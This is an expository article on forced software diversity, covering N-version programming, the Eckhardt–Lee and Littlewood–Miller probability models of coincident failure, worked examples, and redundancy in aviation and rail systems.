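# Forced diversity: the Littlewood–Miller model and training methods that make models disagree

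## Redundant versions, failure and independence

Forced diversity is a way of getting dependable behaviour from software that probably contains mistakes. An organisation commissions two or more programs for the same job and requires their developers to work differently, for example by using different programming languages or algorithms. It hopes the programs will then fail on different occasions, so that one can cover for another. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller published the standard mathematical account in 1989, building on a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Engineers have mostly used the idea in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. In a closely related machine learning method, researchers train several models on the same examples while pushing them to disagree about others. In both fields, the benefit depends on when each program or model fails, which people can't control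 as closely as they would like by changing how it is developed.

### Why a second copy is not enough

Hardware engineers have long guarded against breakdown by adding a spare, since two pumps wear at different rates and a short circuit in one computer leaves its neighbour running. Software does not wear out. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that software fails only because of faults introduced when someone wrote or changed it, and that a program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. A second copy running on another computer will therefore fail on the same input.

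Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket this way in June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which track its motion and attitude, with identical hardware and software. According to Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp's *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (2023), the active unit shut itself down, as designed, after a numeric overflow, but the backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

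Running identical copies of a program can still help. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronized copies of the same software. The second copy kept the system running through 82% of software-caused failures. Many software faults appear only in a particular state of the operating system and the other running processes, and the two machines were seldom in exactly the same state. A second copy therefore helps with faults that depend on rare internal conditions, but not with a logic error that both copies encounter together.

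The obvious remedy is to put a different program in the second computer. Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, trace this idea to nineteenth-century discussions of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. It became an engineering method in the 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed N-version programming. In this method, N teams each write a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. All N programs run on every input, and a decision rule determines the output.

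Avizienis called it a "fundamental conjecture" that independent programming efforts would be unlikely to make similar errors at the same point in two versions, and wrote that the method's effectiveness depended on it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two computer scientists who tested the method, reproduce these passages in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis also suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and testing might save money and increase reliability.

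### Versions, demands and votes

A *version* is one program or trained model for a given task. A *demand* is one input, or sequence of inputs, that a version must handle. A reactor protection system, for example, shuts a reactor down when conditions turn dangerous. A single demand on it is the full series of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors report at regular intervals while the trouble develops. The *demand profile* gives the probability Q(x) of each possible demand x. The theory does not require writing out the full profile, which would be impossible for a real plant.

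Every version has a failure set F, the demands that it mishandles. Its *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the total probability of that set:

pfd = Σ Q(x), summed over every x in F.

The outcome of a version on any given demand is fixed, so the only uncertainty here is which demand comes next. A version's pfd therefore depends on where it is used. If the same program is moved to a plant where other demands are common, its pfd changes even though the code has not.

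This vocabulary carries over to machine learning fairly easily. A *trained model* is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting many adjustable numbers to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Labelled data* are examples paired with the right answer, such as an X-ray with its diagnosis; *unlabelled data* are inputs alone. An *ensemble* is a group of trained models whose predictions are combined or compared. *Distribution shift* means that the inputs in use follow a different demand profile from the training examples, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A model's pfd can then rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

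A system that runs several versions needs a rule for combining their outputs into one. This rule is called the *adjudication*, and what counts as a system failure depends on it. In a *1-out-of-2 system*, either version can trigger the safe action by itself. For example, a reactor can have two protection channels, each with its own sensors and computer. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so the system fails only if both miss the same demand. However, a false alarm from either channel also shuts down the reactor.

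Many systems have no safe action to fall back on, and there a vote is more useful. In a *2-out-of-3 system* the majority output prevails, and the system fails when at least two versions fail. Powell and colleagues describe one at Rome's Termini station, where three computer sections vote on the control of signals and points. Distinct teams wrote the application software for the three sections, in dissimilar languages and with different codings of the data. (Other schemes run one version at a time and call on the next only when the first one's output fails a check.)

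Defenders of N-version programming objected to the "at least two" in that definition. Two failing versions might give different wrong answers, so the vote would yield no answer rather than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson rejected this distinction because, by that reasoning, a program could be made as reliable as anyone liked by having it abort on every run. They are surely right about an aircraft in flight, but the defenders' objection is stronger for a plant that stops safely when its computers disagree.

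### What independence would buy

Two versions fail *independently* if one's failure on a randomly drawn demand doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and are independent, they fail together once in a million. If they instead fail on exactly the same demands, they fail together once in 1,000, so the second version doesn't improve reliability.

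*Covariance* measures the distance from independence:

covariance = P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails).

It is zero under independence, positive when the versions tend to fail together, and negative when they tend to avoid each other's failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, uses a ratio in place of a difference, dividing the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. For two versions with a pfd of 0.001 each, the possibilities run like this:

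| How the failures overlap | Joint failures per million demands | Covariance | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same demand | 0 | −0.000001 | 0 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One failure in a hundred shared | 10 | 0.000009 | 10 |
| Always on the same demand | 1,000 | 0.000999 | 1,000 |

In the "one in a hundred" row, the two versions share only 1% of their failures, and their correlation coefficient is about 0.009. By most standards they look very different, yet they fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Moving from independence to perfect avoidance prevents one joint failure per million demands, whereas moving to complete overlap adds 999.

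Majority voting among three versions depends on independence in the same way. If the versions fail independently, each with a pfd of p, the majority fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million when p is 0.001. If all three share the same faults, the probability is again one in 1,000.

Independence matters even more for proving that a system is reliable. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 demands pass without a failure to be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than one in 1,000. For one in 10,000 the number is 46,000, and for one in a million, by the same proportion, it is about 4.6 million, which few projects could run. If an assessor could assume that two versions fail independently, a few thousand test demands on each would support roughly the one-in-a-million claim. Eckhardt and Lee showed that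 separate development alone does not justify this assumption, though the reduction in testing makes it tempting.

### Three meanings of diversity

People use the word "diversity" for differences in how teams build the versions, in the finished versions, and in when the versions fail. Only differences in when they fail provide protection. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Design Diversity* (2001), describe the three as a chain. A project manager requires different languages or algorithms, which constrain two development processes. These processes produce two versions, and the contents of each version determine which demands it gets wrong. The manager can therefore only indirectly influence whether the versions fail on different demands.

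Two teams with different tools may still write similar programs, because they read the same specification or learned the same textbook method. Programs that look nothing alike may also fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found many coincident failures that came from faults with no visible relation, some of them in entirely different parts of the programs. This puzzled them until they saw that the faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for that particular input, not by the faulty lines themselves. Counting identical faults, as some of their critics did, therefore can't replace running the versions and recording which inputs each one fails on.

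Fault counts also mislead because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. A method might remove most of the faults that two versions share and barely change the pair's pfd, if hardly any demands trigger the faults it removed. Littlewood and colleagues object that most published advice on diversity is based on experience of faults, when it should be based on experience of failures.

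Civil aviation does not quantify the uncertainty. Ashmore and colleagues explain that under DO-178C, the software standard that aircraft makers follow in practice, dissimilar software generally counts as protection on top of the standard's other activities, because the degree of dissimilarity between versions is not usually measurable.

### Natural and forced diversity at Airbus and Boeing

*Natural diversity* is the difference that arises when separate teams work under the same rules but happen to do things differently. *Forced diversity* comes from giving the teams different rules. Terms vary. In *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, Baudry and Monperrus (2014) report the terms "random" and "enforced" for these two kinds, and use "natural diversity" for alternatives that already exist on the market, such as competing web browsers.

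Airbus has used forced diversity in flight software since the A320, which entered service in 1988. Its electrical flight controls have two types of computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel running different programs, and cuts itself off if the two diverge. Pitch control therefore uses four different programs. The two types also have different specifications, with one performing simpler functions than the other. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris regard the simpler type as more robust for that reason.

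Their paper also describes a case in which separate design teams no longer produced enough diversity on their own. As the number of electronic component suppliers fell, teams choosing parts separately became more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus responded by having the teams agree to choose different parts, which Traverse and colleagues describe as a move from "random" dissimilarity to managed dissimilarity.

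It is harder to say how much the diverse software has contributed. Traverse and colleagues call the use of two computer types "fully justified" by service experience and cite two flights. On an A320, both computers of one type stopped working after an air-conditioning failure, because a batch contained a component that could not withstand the heat. On an A340, an odd hardware failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both incidents are good reasons to use diverse hardware, but neither involved a software fault. Certification did not depend on the diverse software either, and Littlewood and colleagues describe it as an additional source of confidence. Using two types also does not prevent computers of the same type from failing together. In June 2020 the three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched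 down. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic braking, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet from the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues class this as a failure of software that had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles.

Boeing used diverse processors in the 777 but decided against diverse software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, who cite Yeh's *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (1998), the company's reason was that software diversity would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements, which state what the software is supposed to do.

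This is a serious objection, because an error in the requirements reaches every version written from them, however different the teams. DO-178C contains the same warning about any work completed before development of the versions separates. Boeing in effect chose to reduce the mistakes that all versions would share, and gave up having a second program to catch the mistakes peculiar to one. The service record cannot settle whether that was the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure from a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions, but they found too little public data to tell whether spending the same money on a single program would have worked as well.

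## Why independently developed versions fail together: the Eckhardt–Lee model

Service records can't establish how much a second version is worth, but a probability model can show what to expect from one and which assumptions the answer depends on. Later work starts from the model in Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Earlier modellers had either assumed that versions fail independently, as hardware engineers did for their components, or added a single correlation factor. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number was enough, because the chance that several programs fail together probably varies from input to input. They instead used a function with a separate value for each input.

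### Two random draws

The model has two random draws. The first is the demand, X, which is drawn according to the demand profile Q. The second is the version, because nobody knows before a team starts work which program it will write or which mistakes that program will contain. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treat development as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write to the specification, some of them much more likely than others. S(π) is the probability that development produces the program π.

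Once the program exists, its outcome on each demand is fixed. Its score υ(π, x) is 1 if program π fails on demand x and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging the score over all possible programs gives the *difficulty function*:

θ(x) = Σ S(π) υ(π, x), summed over all programs π.

If an organisation could run the same project thousands of times with fresh teams, θ(x) would be the proportion of the resulting versions that failed on x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors". Its later name, "difficulty", is slightly misleading because θ(x) depends on how people develop the software as well as on the demand. Better testing or a different programming language may make the same demand easier.

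Averaging once more, this time over demands, gives the expected pfd of a single version:

E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x), summed over all demands x.

### Independent on each demand, dependent overall

Suppose two teams now work without influencing each other. In the model, their versions are two separate draws from S, so learning which program the first team wrote reveals nothing about the second team's program. For one fixed demand x, the probability that both versions fail is

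P(both fail on x) = Σ Σ S(π₁) S(π₂) υ(π₁, x) υ(π₂, x).

Each factor involves only one of the two programs, so the double sum splits into a product of two single sums:

P(both fail on x) = [Σ S(π₁) υ(π₁, x)] × [Σ S(π₂) υ(π₂, x)] = θ(x)².

The versions therefore fail independently on any particular demand. This independence is *conditional* because it holds given the demand. It is already a strict interpretation of "independent development", and Littlewood and colleagues suggest that advocates of diversity might regard it as an ideal that no project could reach.

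In operation, however, nobody knows which demand will come next. Averaging over the demand profile gives

P(both fail on X) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²].

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between demands, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's central result:

P(both fail on X) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two versions' expected pfds, which is the probability that both would fail if they failed independently. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative. We should therefore expect two versions from the same development process to fail together more often than they would if they failed independently, and the excess is exactly that variance.

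The reason is that a failure is evidence about the demand. Suppose an engineer learns that one version has just failed, but not what the demand was. Hard demands cause more failures than easy ones, so this was probably a hard demand, and the second version has to handle the same one. Dividing the joint probability by E[θ] shows how much the engineer should now worry:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

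An engineer who already knew the demand would learn nothing about the second version from the first one's failure.

Eckhardt and Lee compare the situation to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each shows tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but because they share the condition, both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, more than the 0.25 that independence predicts.

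Independence requires Var(θ) to be zero, so θ, however low, must be the same for every demand that can occur (strictly, for all except a set of demands with total probability zero). Anyone who multiplies two versions' failure probabilities to find the probability that both fail therefore assumes that no demand is harder than any other. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

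This result is an average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might write, and a particular pair can behave quite differently. For example, if there are ten equally likely programs and ten equally likely demands, and each program fails on a different demand, then θ is 0.1 everywhere. The two teams write the same program one time in ten, and their versions then fail together on a tenth of demands. Otherwise, their versions never fail together. The average probability of joint failure is therefore 0.01, as independence predicts, although no single pair has independent failures.

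### Five demands and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues give a small invented example in which every quantity is visible. There are five possible demands and four possible programs:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demand, Q(x) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
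| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Difficulty, θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on x₄, for example, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. A single version fails on a random demand with probability

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

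For two independently drawn versions, each difficulty is squared:

0.001 × 0.1² + 0.004 × 0.6² + 0.0045 × 0.7² + 0.0005 × 0.3² = 0.0037.

If the two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0058², or about 0.000034. The pair actually fails about 110 times as often, and only about a third less often than a single version. Once the first version has failed, the chance that the second fails too is 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%. This chance is so high because the first failure is evidence about which demand occurred. It raises the probability that the demand was x₃ or x₄ from less than 1% to 96%.

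Again, 0.0037 is an average over very different pairs. With probability 0.42, exactly one of the teams writes program 4, and the two versions never fail together. With probability 0.36, each team writes program 2 or program 3, which fail on exactly the same demands, so the second version prevents no failures.

### When a majority vote does worse than one version

In a 1-out-of-2 system, a second version can't make things worse on average, because θ² is never larger than θ. A 2-out-of-3 vote has no such guarantee. On any one demand the versions fail independently, so the formula for a vote among independent versions applies, with θ in place of p. The terms for exactly two failures and for all three add up to

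3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³ = 3θ² − 2θ³.

Subtracting θ, the failure probability of one version, from that of a majority of three leaves θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1). This is negative when θ is between 0 and ½, so voting helps. It is positive when θ is between ½ and 1, so if most possible versions get a demand wrong, a majority of three is more likely to be wrong than one version picked at random.

In the five-demand example, voting makes failure less likely on x₂ and x₅ but more likely on x₃ and x₄, which come up more often. The vote's total failure probability is about 0.0063, slightly worse than the 0.0058 of a single version. If versions failed independently, it would be only about 0.0001. Adding more voters raises the failure probability towards 0.0085, the combined probability of x₃ and x₄, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on every demand whose difficulty exceeds ½.

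Eckhardt and Lee derived this limit in general and found that adding versions can lower the failure probability up to a point and then raise it. In one case they constructed, the failure probability was lowest with seven versions, though a vote among many more versions still failed less often than a single version.

For hardware components that fail independently, majority voting improves on a single component whenever the component's failure probability is below ½. Eckhardt and Lee showed that an average failure probability below ½ isn't enough for software. In their model, voting beats a single version on average if, for every band of difficulty above ½, demands in the mirror-image band below ½ are at least as probable. For example, demands with difficulty between 0.6 and 0.7 must be no more common than demands with difficulty between 0.3 and 0.4.

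The condition works because voting's gains and losses are symmetric. Voting lowers the failure probability by 0.084 on a demand with difficulty 0.3 and raises it by the same amount on a demand with difficulty 0.7. In the five-demand example, x₄ is nine times as likely as x₅, and no demand has difficulty 0.4 to offset x₃. The easy demand x₁ makes up 99% of the profile, but voting can't reduce failures there because every program already handles it.

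The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so voting can still help when the condition doesn't hold. It always holds if θ never exceeds ½. That seems a reasonable hope for carefully built software, since a demand on which most competent teams go wrong should be rare. Eckhardt and Lee described a case with a difficulty of 0.6 as "perhaps highly unlikely".

Even then, the gain can be far smaller than it would be if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical profile they thought reasonable, in which about 99% of demands cause no version to fail and each of the rest causes at most one version in ten to fail. A single version fails on about 2 in 10,000 demands. A five-version vote cuts this rate by a factor of roughly 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion demands would take seventeen versions,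 instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

### One program on two demands

The algebra treats programs and demands alike, which Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, called a "precise duality". It is easiest to see in the notation of Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which this section has been using. The score υ(π, x) depends on one program and one demand, each with its own probability distribution. Averaging over programs first gives the difficulty of each demand. Averaging over demands first gives the pfd of each program:

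φ(π) = Σ Q(x) υ(π, x), summed over all demands x.

Now take one program, drawn at random, and run it on two independently drawn demands. The same steps as before, with the two sums exchanged, lead to

P(it fails on both) = E[φ²] = (E[φ])² + Var(φ).

When a program runs on two independently chosen demands, its failures are independent if we know which program it is, but not if we don't, because the first failure suggests that the program is a bad one. This is why people trust a program less after seeing it fail. The Eckhardt–Lee result applies the same reasoning to two programs running on one demand. If the first program fails, that suggests that the demand is difficult, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

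The two effects needn't be the same size. In the five-demand example, the four programs have pfds of 0.0055, 0.0085, 0.0085 and 0.0005. A randomly drawn program fails on two successive demands about 1.4 times as often as it would if the failures were independent, while two randomly drawn programs fail together on one demand 110 times as often. The programs are all fairly reliable, but the demands range from ones that every program handles to one on which 70% of them fail.

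In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) also applied this reasoning to hardware whose failure probability varies with its operating environment. For instance, two identical pumps in the same overheated room are more likely to break down together, even if neither affects the other.

### The population of possible programs

Eckhardt and Lee offered two ways to understand the odd idea that a software project is a random draw from "all possible programs." The population could be an existing group of programmers, any of whom might have taken the job, or the imagined results of repeating the project many times. Nobody could list the members of such a population or their probabilities, but the derivation holds for any distribution S, provided that both teams draw independently from the same one.

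Real teams may not draw their versions separately. In a doctoral thesis on the model's assumptions, Salako lists common reasons for doubt: teams communicate at least indirectly, their members often had a similar education and use the same reference books, and the project's managers send them the same clarifications and amendments. A shared education arguably doesn't violate the assumption of separate draws. If every programmer who might have joined either team learned the same faulty method, θ is high on the demands where that method fails, so the model already allows for it. A mistaken idea that passes from one team to the other during the project does violate the assumption, because it links the two draws.

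One would normally expect leaks between teams to make joint failures more common. Eckhardt and Lee's result is a useful warning because it predicts excess joint failures even between teams with no contact. Salako points out, however, that teams can also correct each other's misunderstandings when they talk, which may make each version more reliable while making the versions more alike. Perfect isolation is therefore not obviously best.

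### Measuring difficulty

Estimating θ for even one demand requires many versions written independently to the same specification, but a safety project has two or three. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, conclude that estimating θ will normally be impossible for real projects.

Researchers can estimate the difficulty function θ for small problems that thousands of people have solved. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, ran more than 6,000 programs written for one fairly simple specification. Many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs, usually because their programmers had made the same mistake. Even so, θ varied fairly little across inputs, and pairing two programs would on average have improved reliability nearly as much as independence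 predicts.

Bishop and Strigini give figures for about 3,000 first attempts at a problem of this kind. About 10% of the programs failed on the easiest demand and 23% on the hardest. Using the ratio of these two rates, their formula shows that pairs of such programs would on average fail together at most about 17% more often than independence predicts, whatever the demand profile.

Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, studied programs written for about sixty problems from an online programming contest, and obtained more reliable groups by discarding the worst programs step by step. Failures were close to independent on average only among programs too unreliable to use in a reactor. Among reliable programs, a pair failed about 100 times less often than a single version. That is a large gain, but if each version failed once in 10,000 demands, for example, a pair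 with independent failures would fail 10,000 times less often.

Language models may make such measurements easier. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. The "population of possible programs" is then much less abstract, because each run of the model is a draw from a definite distribution. However, any θ measured this way would describe that language model and its instructions, and human teams might find different demands hard.

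### What a second version still buys

A 1-out-of-2 pair still has a lower average pfd than a single version, except in the extreme case where every demand defeats either all possible versions or none, when the two averages are equal. Bishop and Strigini also show that the pair's average pfd is at most the single version's average multiplied by the highest value of θ. So if no demand defeats more than one in ten of the possible versions, a pair fails, on average, at most a tenth as often as a single version.

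The average can also understate the benefit of a second version, because a manager buys one system and needs that one to be good enough. If the five-demand example requires a pfd below 0.005, only program 4 meets the requirement alone, so a project with a single version has a 30% chance of success. Two independently drawn versions raise that chance to 63%, even though the average pfd falls by only about a third.

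An assessor can't get the pair's pfd by multiplying the two versions' pfds. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the assessor has to measure the reliability of the pair itself, which removes the saving in testing. But the calculation assumes that both teams find the same demands hard, and a project manager may be able to change that.

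## How deliberately varied methods can fail less alike: the Littlewood–Miller model

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams find the same demands hard because their programs come from the same probability distribution. Littlewood and Miller gave each team its own distribution. They used the word *methodology* for the constraints on a version's development, such as a required programming language or testing regime. The model represents each methodology as a probability distribution over the programs a team might write. SA(π) is the probability that a team using methodology A writes program π, and SB(π) is the probability under methodology B. A program that is likely under A may be impossible under B, in which case SB(π) is zero.

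### A difficulty function for each methodology

Each methodology now has its own difficulty function:

θA(x) = Σ SA(π) υ(π, x), summed over all programs π,

θB(x) = Σ SB(π) υ(π, x), summed over all programs π.

A demand can therefore be hard for teams using A and easy for teams using B. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, imagine a choice between the programming languages Pascal and C. Pascal has strict checks against mixing up types of data, which generally prevent mistakes. But suppose these checks make a few special routines, used by only a few demands, much harder to write. The Pascal team would then be at a disadvantage on those demands, and the C team on most of the others.

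The teams still work separately, so their programs are independent draws, though from different distributions. For a fixed demand x, the double sum over pairs of programs again splits into a product:

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) θB(x).

Averaging over the demand profile gives

P(both fail on X) = Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x) = E[θAθB].

The covariance of the two difficulty functions is the average product of their departures from their own means:

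Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA])(θB − E[θB])] = E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB].

Rearranging gives Littlewood and Miller's result:

P(both fail on X) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The product E[θA]E[θB] would be the probability that both versions fail if their failures were independent. If θA and θB are the same function, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Unlike a variance, which averages squares, a covariance can be negative. A demand that is harder than average for A teams and easier than average for B teams contributes a negative amount. If such demands outweigh those that both kinds of team find hard or both find easy, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

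The conditional probability changes in the same way:

P(B version fails, given that the A version failed) = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA].

If the A version fails on a demand, that demand was probably hard for A teams, but not necessarily for B teams. If B teams do well on the demands that A teams find hard, the A version's failure is a reason to trust the B version more. Exact independence is also easier to get, at least in theory. Two versions from one methodology fail independently only if every demand is equally hard, whereas with two methodologies it is enough for one of them to have a constant difficulty function.

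### Two methods with opposite weaknesses

Suppose that demands fall into two equally common classes, and that methodologies A and B are mirror images of each other:

| Probability of failure | Class 1 | Class 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A version | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| One B version | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Two A versions, both failing | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0164 |
| One A and one B version, both failing | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

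If versions failed independently, a pair would fail together with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Two A versions fail together more often than that, with probability 0.0164, and the mixed pair less often, with probability 0.0036. The covariance for the mixed pair is therefore 0.0036 − 0.01 = −0.0064.

When an A version fails, there is a 90% chance that the demand belonged to class 2. A second A version then has a 16.4% chance of failing on the same demand, but a B version has only a 3.6% chance, well below the 10% that applies without any information about the demand.

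Littlewood and colleagues describe how a manager might aim for this. After choosing a method that works best on one class of demands, the manager looks for another that is equally reliable overall but works best on the other class. The manager could even staff the two teams in the same way. However, developers seldom know the strengths of their methods in such detail.

The example also favors forced diversity, because every demand in it is hard for one of the two methods. If the two classes together make up only 1% of demands, and no version ever fails on the other 99%, a single version of either kind fails on average once in 1,000 demands. In a million demands, two A versions fail together 164 times and a mixed pair 36 times, while independent versions would fail together once. The covariance for the mixed pair is now positive because both methods find the same 99% of demands easy, and this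 similarity outweighs their opposite weaknesses on the remaining 1%. To do better than independent versions here, each method would have to produce versions that almost never fail on the demands the other finds hard.

The mixed pair still fails less than a quarter as often as two A versions. For reliable software, forced diversity seems realistically to make the versions' tendency to fail together much weaker, without removing it. Some demands are also likely to be hard under any method. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions.

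Littlewood and colleagues were similarly doubtful about negative covariance, which they thought might be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Littlewood and Miller had calculated a negative correlation from one set of experimental data, but the case was rather contrived, and nobody had a way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system. With such a justification, an assessor could multiply the two versions' probabilities of failure on demand and treat the product as a cautious upper limit on the probability that both fail together.

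### Mixing compared with the average

Let AA, BB and AB stand for the expected pfds of the three possible pairs, so that AA = E[θA²], BB = E[θB²] and AB = E[θAθB]. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Lorenzo Strigini, that AB is never worse than the average of AA and BB. A square can't be negative, so

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB] = AA + BB − 2AB,

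and therefore

AB ≤ (AA + BB) / 2.

The proof makes no assumptions about the demands, the programs or the profile. It also gives the size of the gain, since the gap between AB and the average is exactly half of E[(θA − θB)²]. In the mirror-image example, the two difficulty functions differ by 0.16 on every demand. Half of 0.16² is 0.0128, which is the difference between 0.0164 and 0.0036. If two methods look very different but lead to the same failure probability on every demand, the gap is zero.

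The same algebra shows what a manager gains by requiring different methods instead of letting the teams choose. Suppose each team tosses a coin to decide between A and B. Both programs then come from the same mixed distribution, and the Eckhardt–Lee model applies with a difficulty of (θA + θB)/2. In the mirror-image example this is 0.10 for both classes, so the pair's expected pfd is 0.01. The coin tosses give the teams different methods only half the time. Requiring different methods every time lowers the expected pfd to 0.0036.

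Forced diversity therefore works by making the two developments *dependent*, because each team must avoid the other's method. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini think the common advice to develop versions as "independently" as possible confuses people. Airbus created this kind of dependence when it had its teams agree to choose different components.

### What "indifference" has to mean

Being better than the average of AA and BB doesn't make AB better than both. Keep A as it was, and replace B with a methodology whose versions fail with probability 0.06 on class 1 and 0.14 on class 2, with the two classes equally common again:

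| Pair | Both fail, class 1 | Both fail, class 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0164 |
| BB | 0.0036 | 0.0196 | 0.0116 |
| AB | 0.0012 | 0.0252 | 0.0132 |

AB does better than the average of AA and BB, which is 0.0140, but BB does better still. Both methodologies fail more often on class 2, especially A. Replacing one B version with an A version reduces joint failures on class 1, where they were already rare, but increases them by more on class 2, where they were common.

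In general, AB is better than BB exactly when E[θAθB] is less than E[θB²]. That is, on the demands where some B version has failed, a new A version must be less likely to fail than a new B version. Here the A version fails on 13.2% of those demands and the B version on 11.6%, so the condition isn't met.

Single versions from A and B are equally reliable in this example, since both fail on 10% of demands. Equal reliability is therefore not enough to guarantee that forcing diversity helps. AB is never worse than the average of AA and BB, so when AA equals BB, or in symbols E[θA²] = E[θB²], AB is guaranteed to do no worse than either, as Littlewood and Miller proved. If single versions from the two methodologies are equally reliable, this condition means that difficulty varies by the same amount from demand to demand under both.

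A manager who has no idea whether AA or BB is better still has a weaker argument for choosing AB. Tossing a coin to choose between AA and BB gives an expected pfd halfway between theirs, and AB's is no higher than that. In the example, the coin toss gives 0.0140 and AB gives 0.0132, so the manager should choose AB. Salako compares this manager to an engineer who knows that one of two balls bounces higher, but not which. The engineer gives each ball an even chance of being the better one, which is different from finding in the laboratory that they bounce equally high. If the manager later learns how A and B perform on each class, the right choice becomes BB.

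Summaries of the theory don't always distinguish these conditions. Littlewood and colleagues write that a pair built by different methods will always be more reliable than the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts, provided the versions are equally reliable in both cases. The example shows this is too strong if "equally reliable" refers to the average pfd. Littlewood and Strigini state the condition more carefully, as having no reason to prefer one process over the other. But they illustrate it with a project where experience has shown that the choice of language hardly affects reliability, and conclude that the project should use both languages. Such experience shows only that E[θA] and E[θB] are close. Using both languages is still the better choice for a manager who doesn't know which one's failures are more concentrated on particular demands, but it isn't certain to produce the best pair.

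Indifference also depends on where the system will be used. In the mirror-image example, AA and BB are equal only because the two classes are equally common. If more than 90% of demands came from class 2, BB would be the best pair, even though neither methodology had changed.

Salako works out how different two methodologies of unequal quality must be for AB to match or beat both same-method pairs. Dividing AB by √(AA × BB) gives a measure of similarity that runs from 0, when no demand is hard for both, to 1, when the difficulty functions are proportional. AB is at least as good as both same-method pairs exactly when this similarity is no greater than √(smaller/larger), where "smaller" and "larger" refer to AA and BB. In the example the similarity is 0.96, above the limit of 0.84. If one same-method pair failed ten times as often as the other, the limit would be 0.32. If A were better than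 B on every demand, AA would be the best pair however different the methods were.

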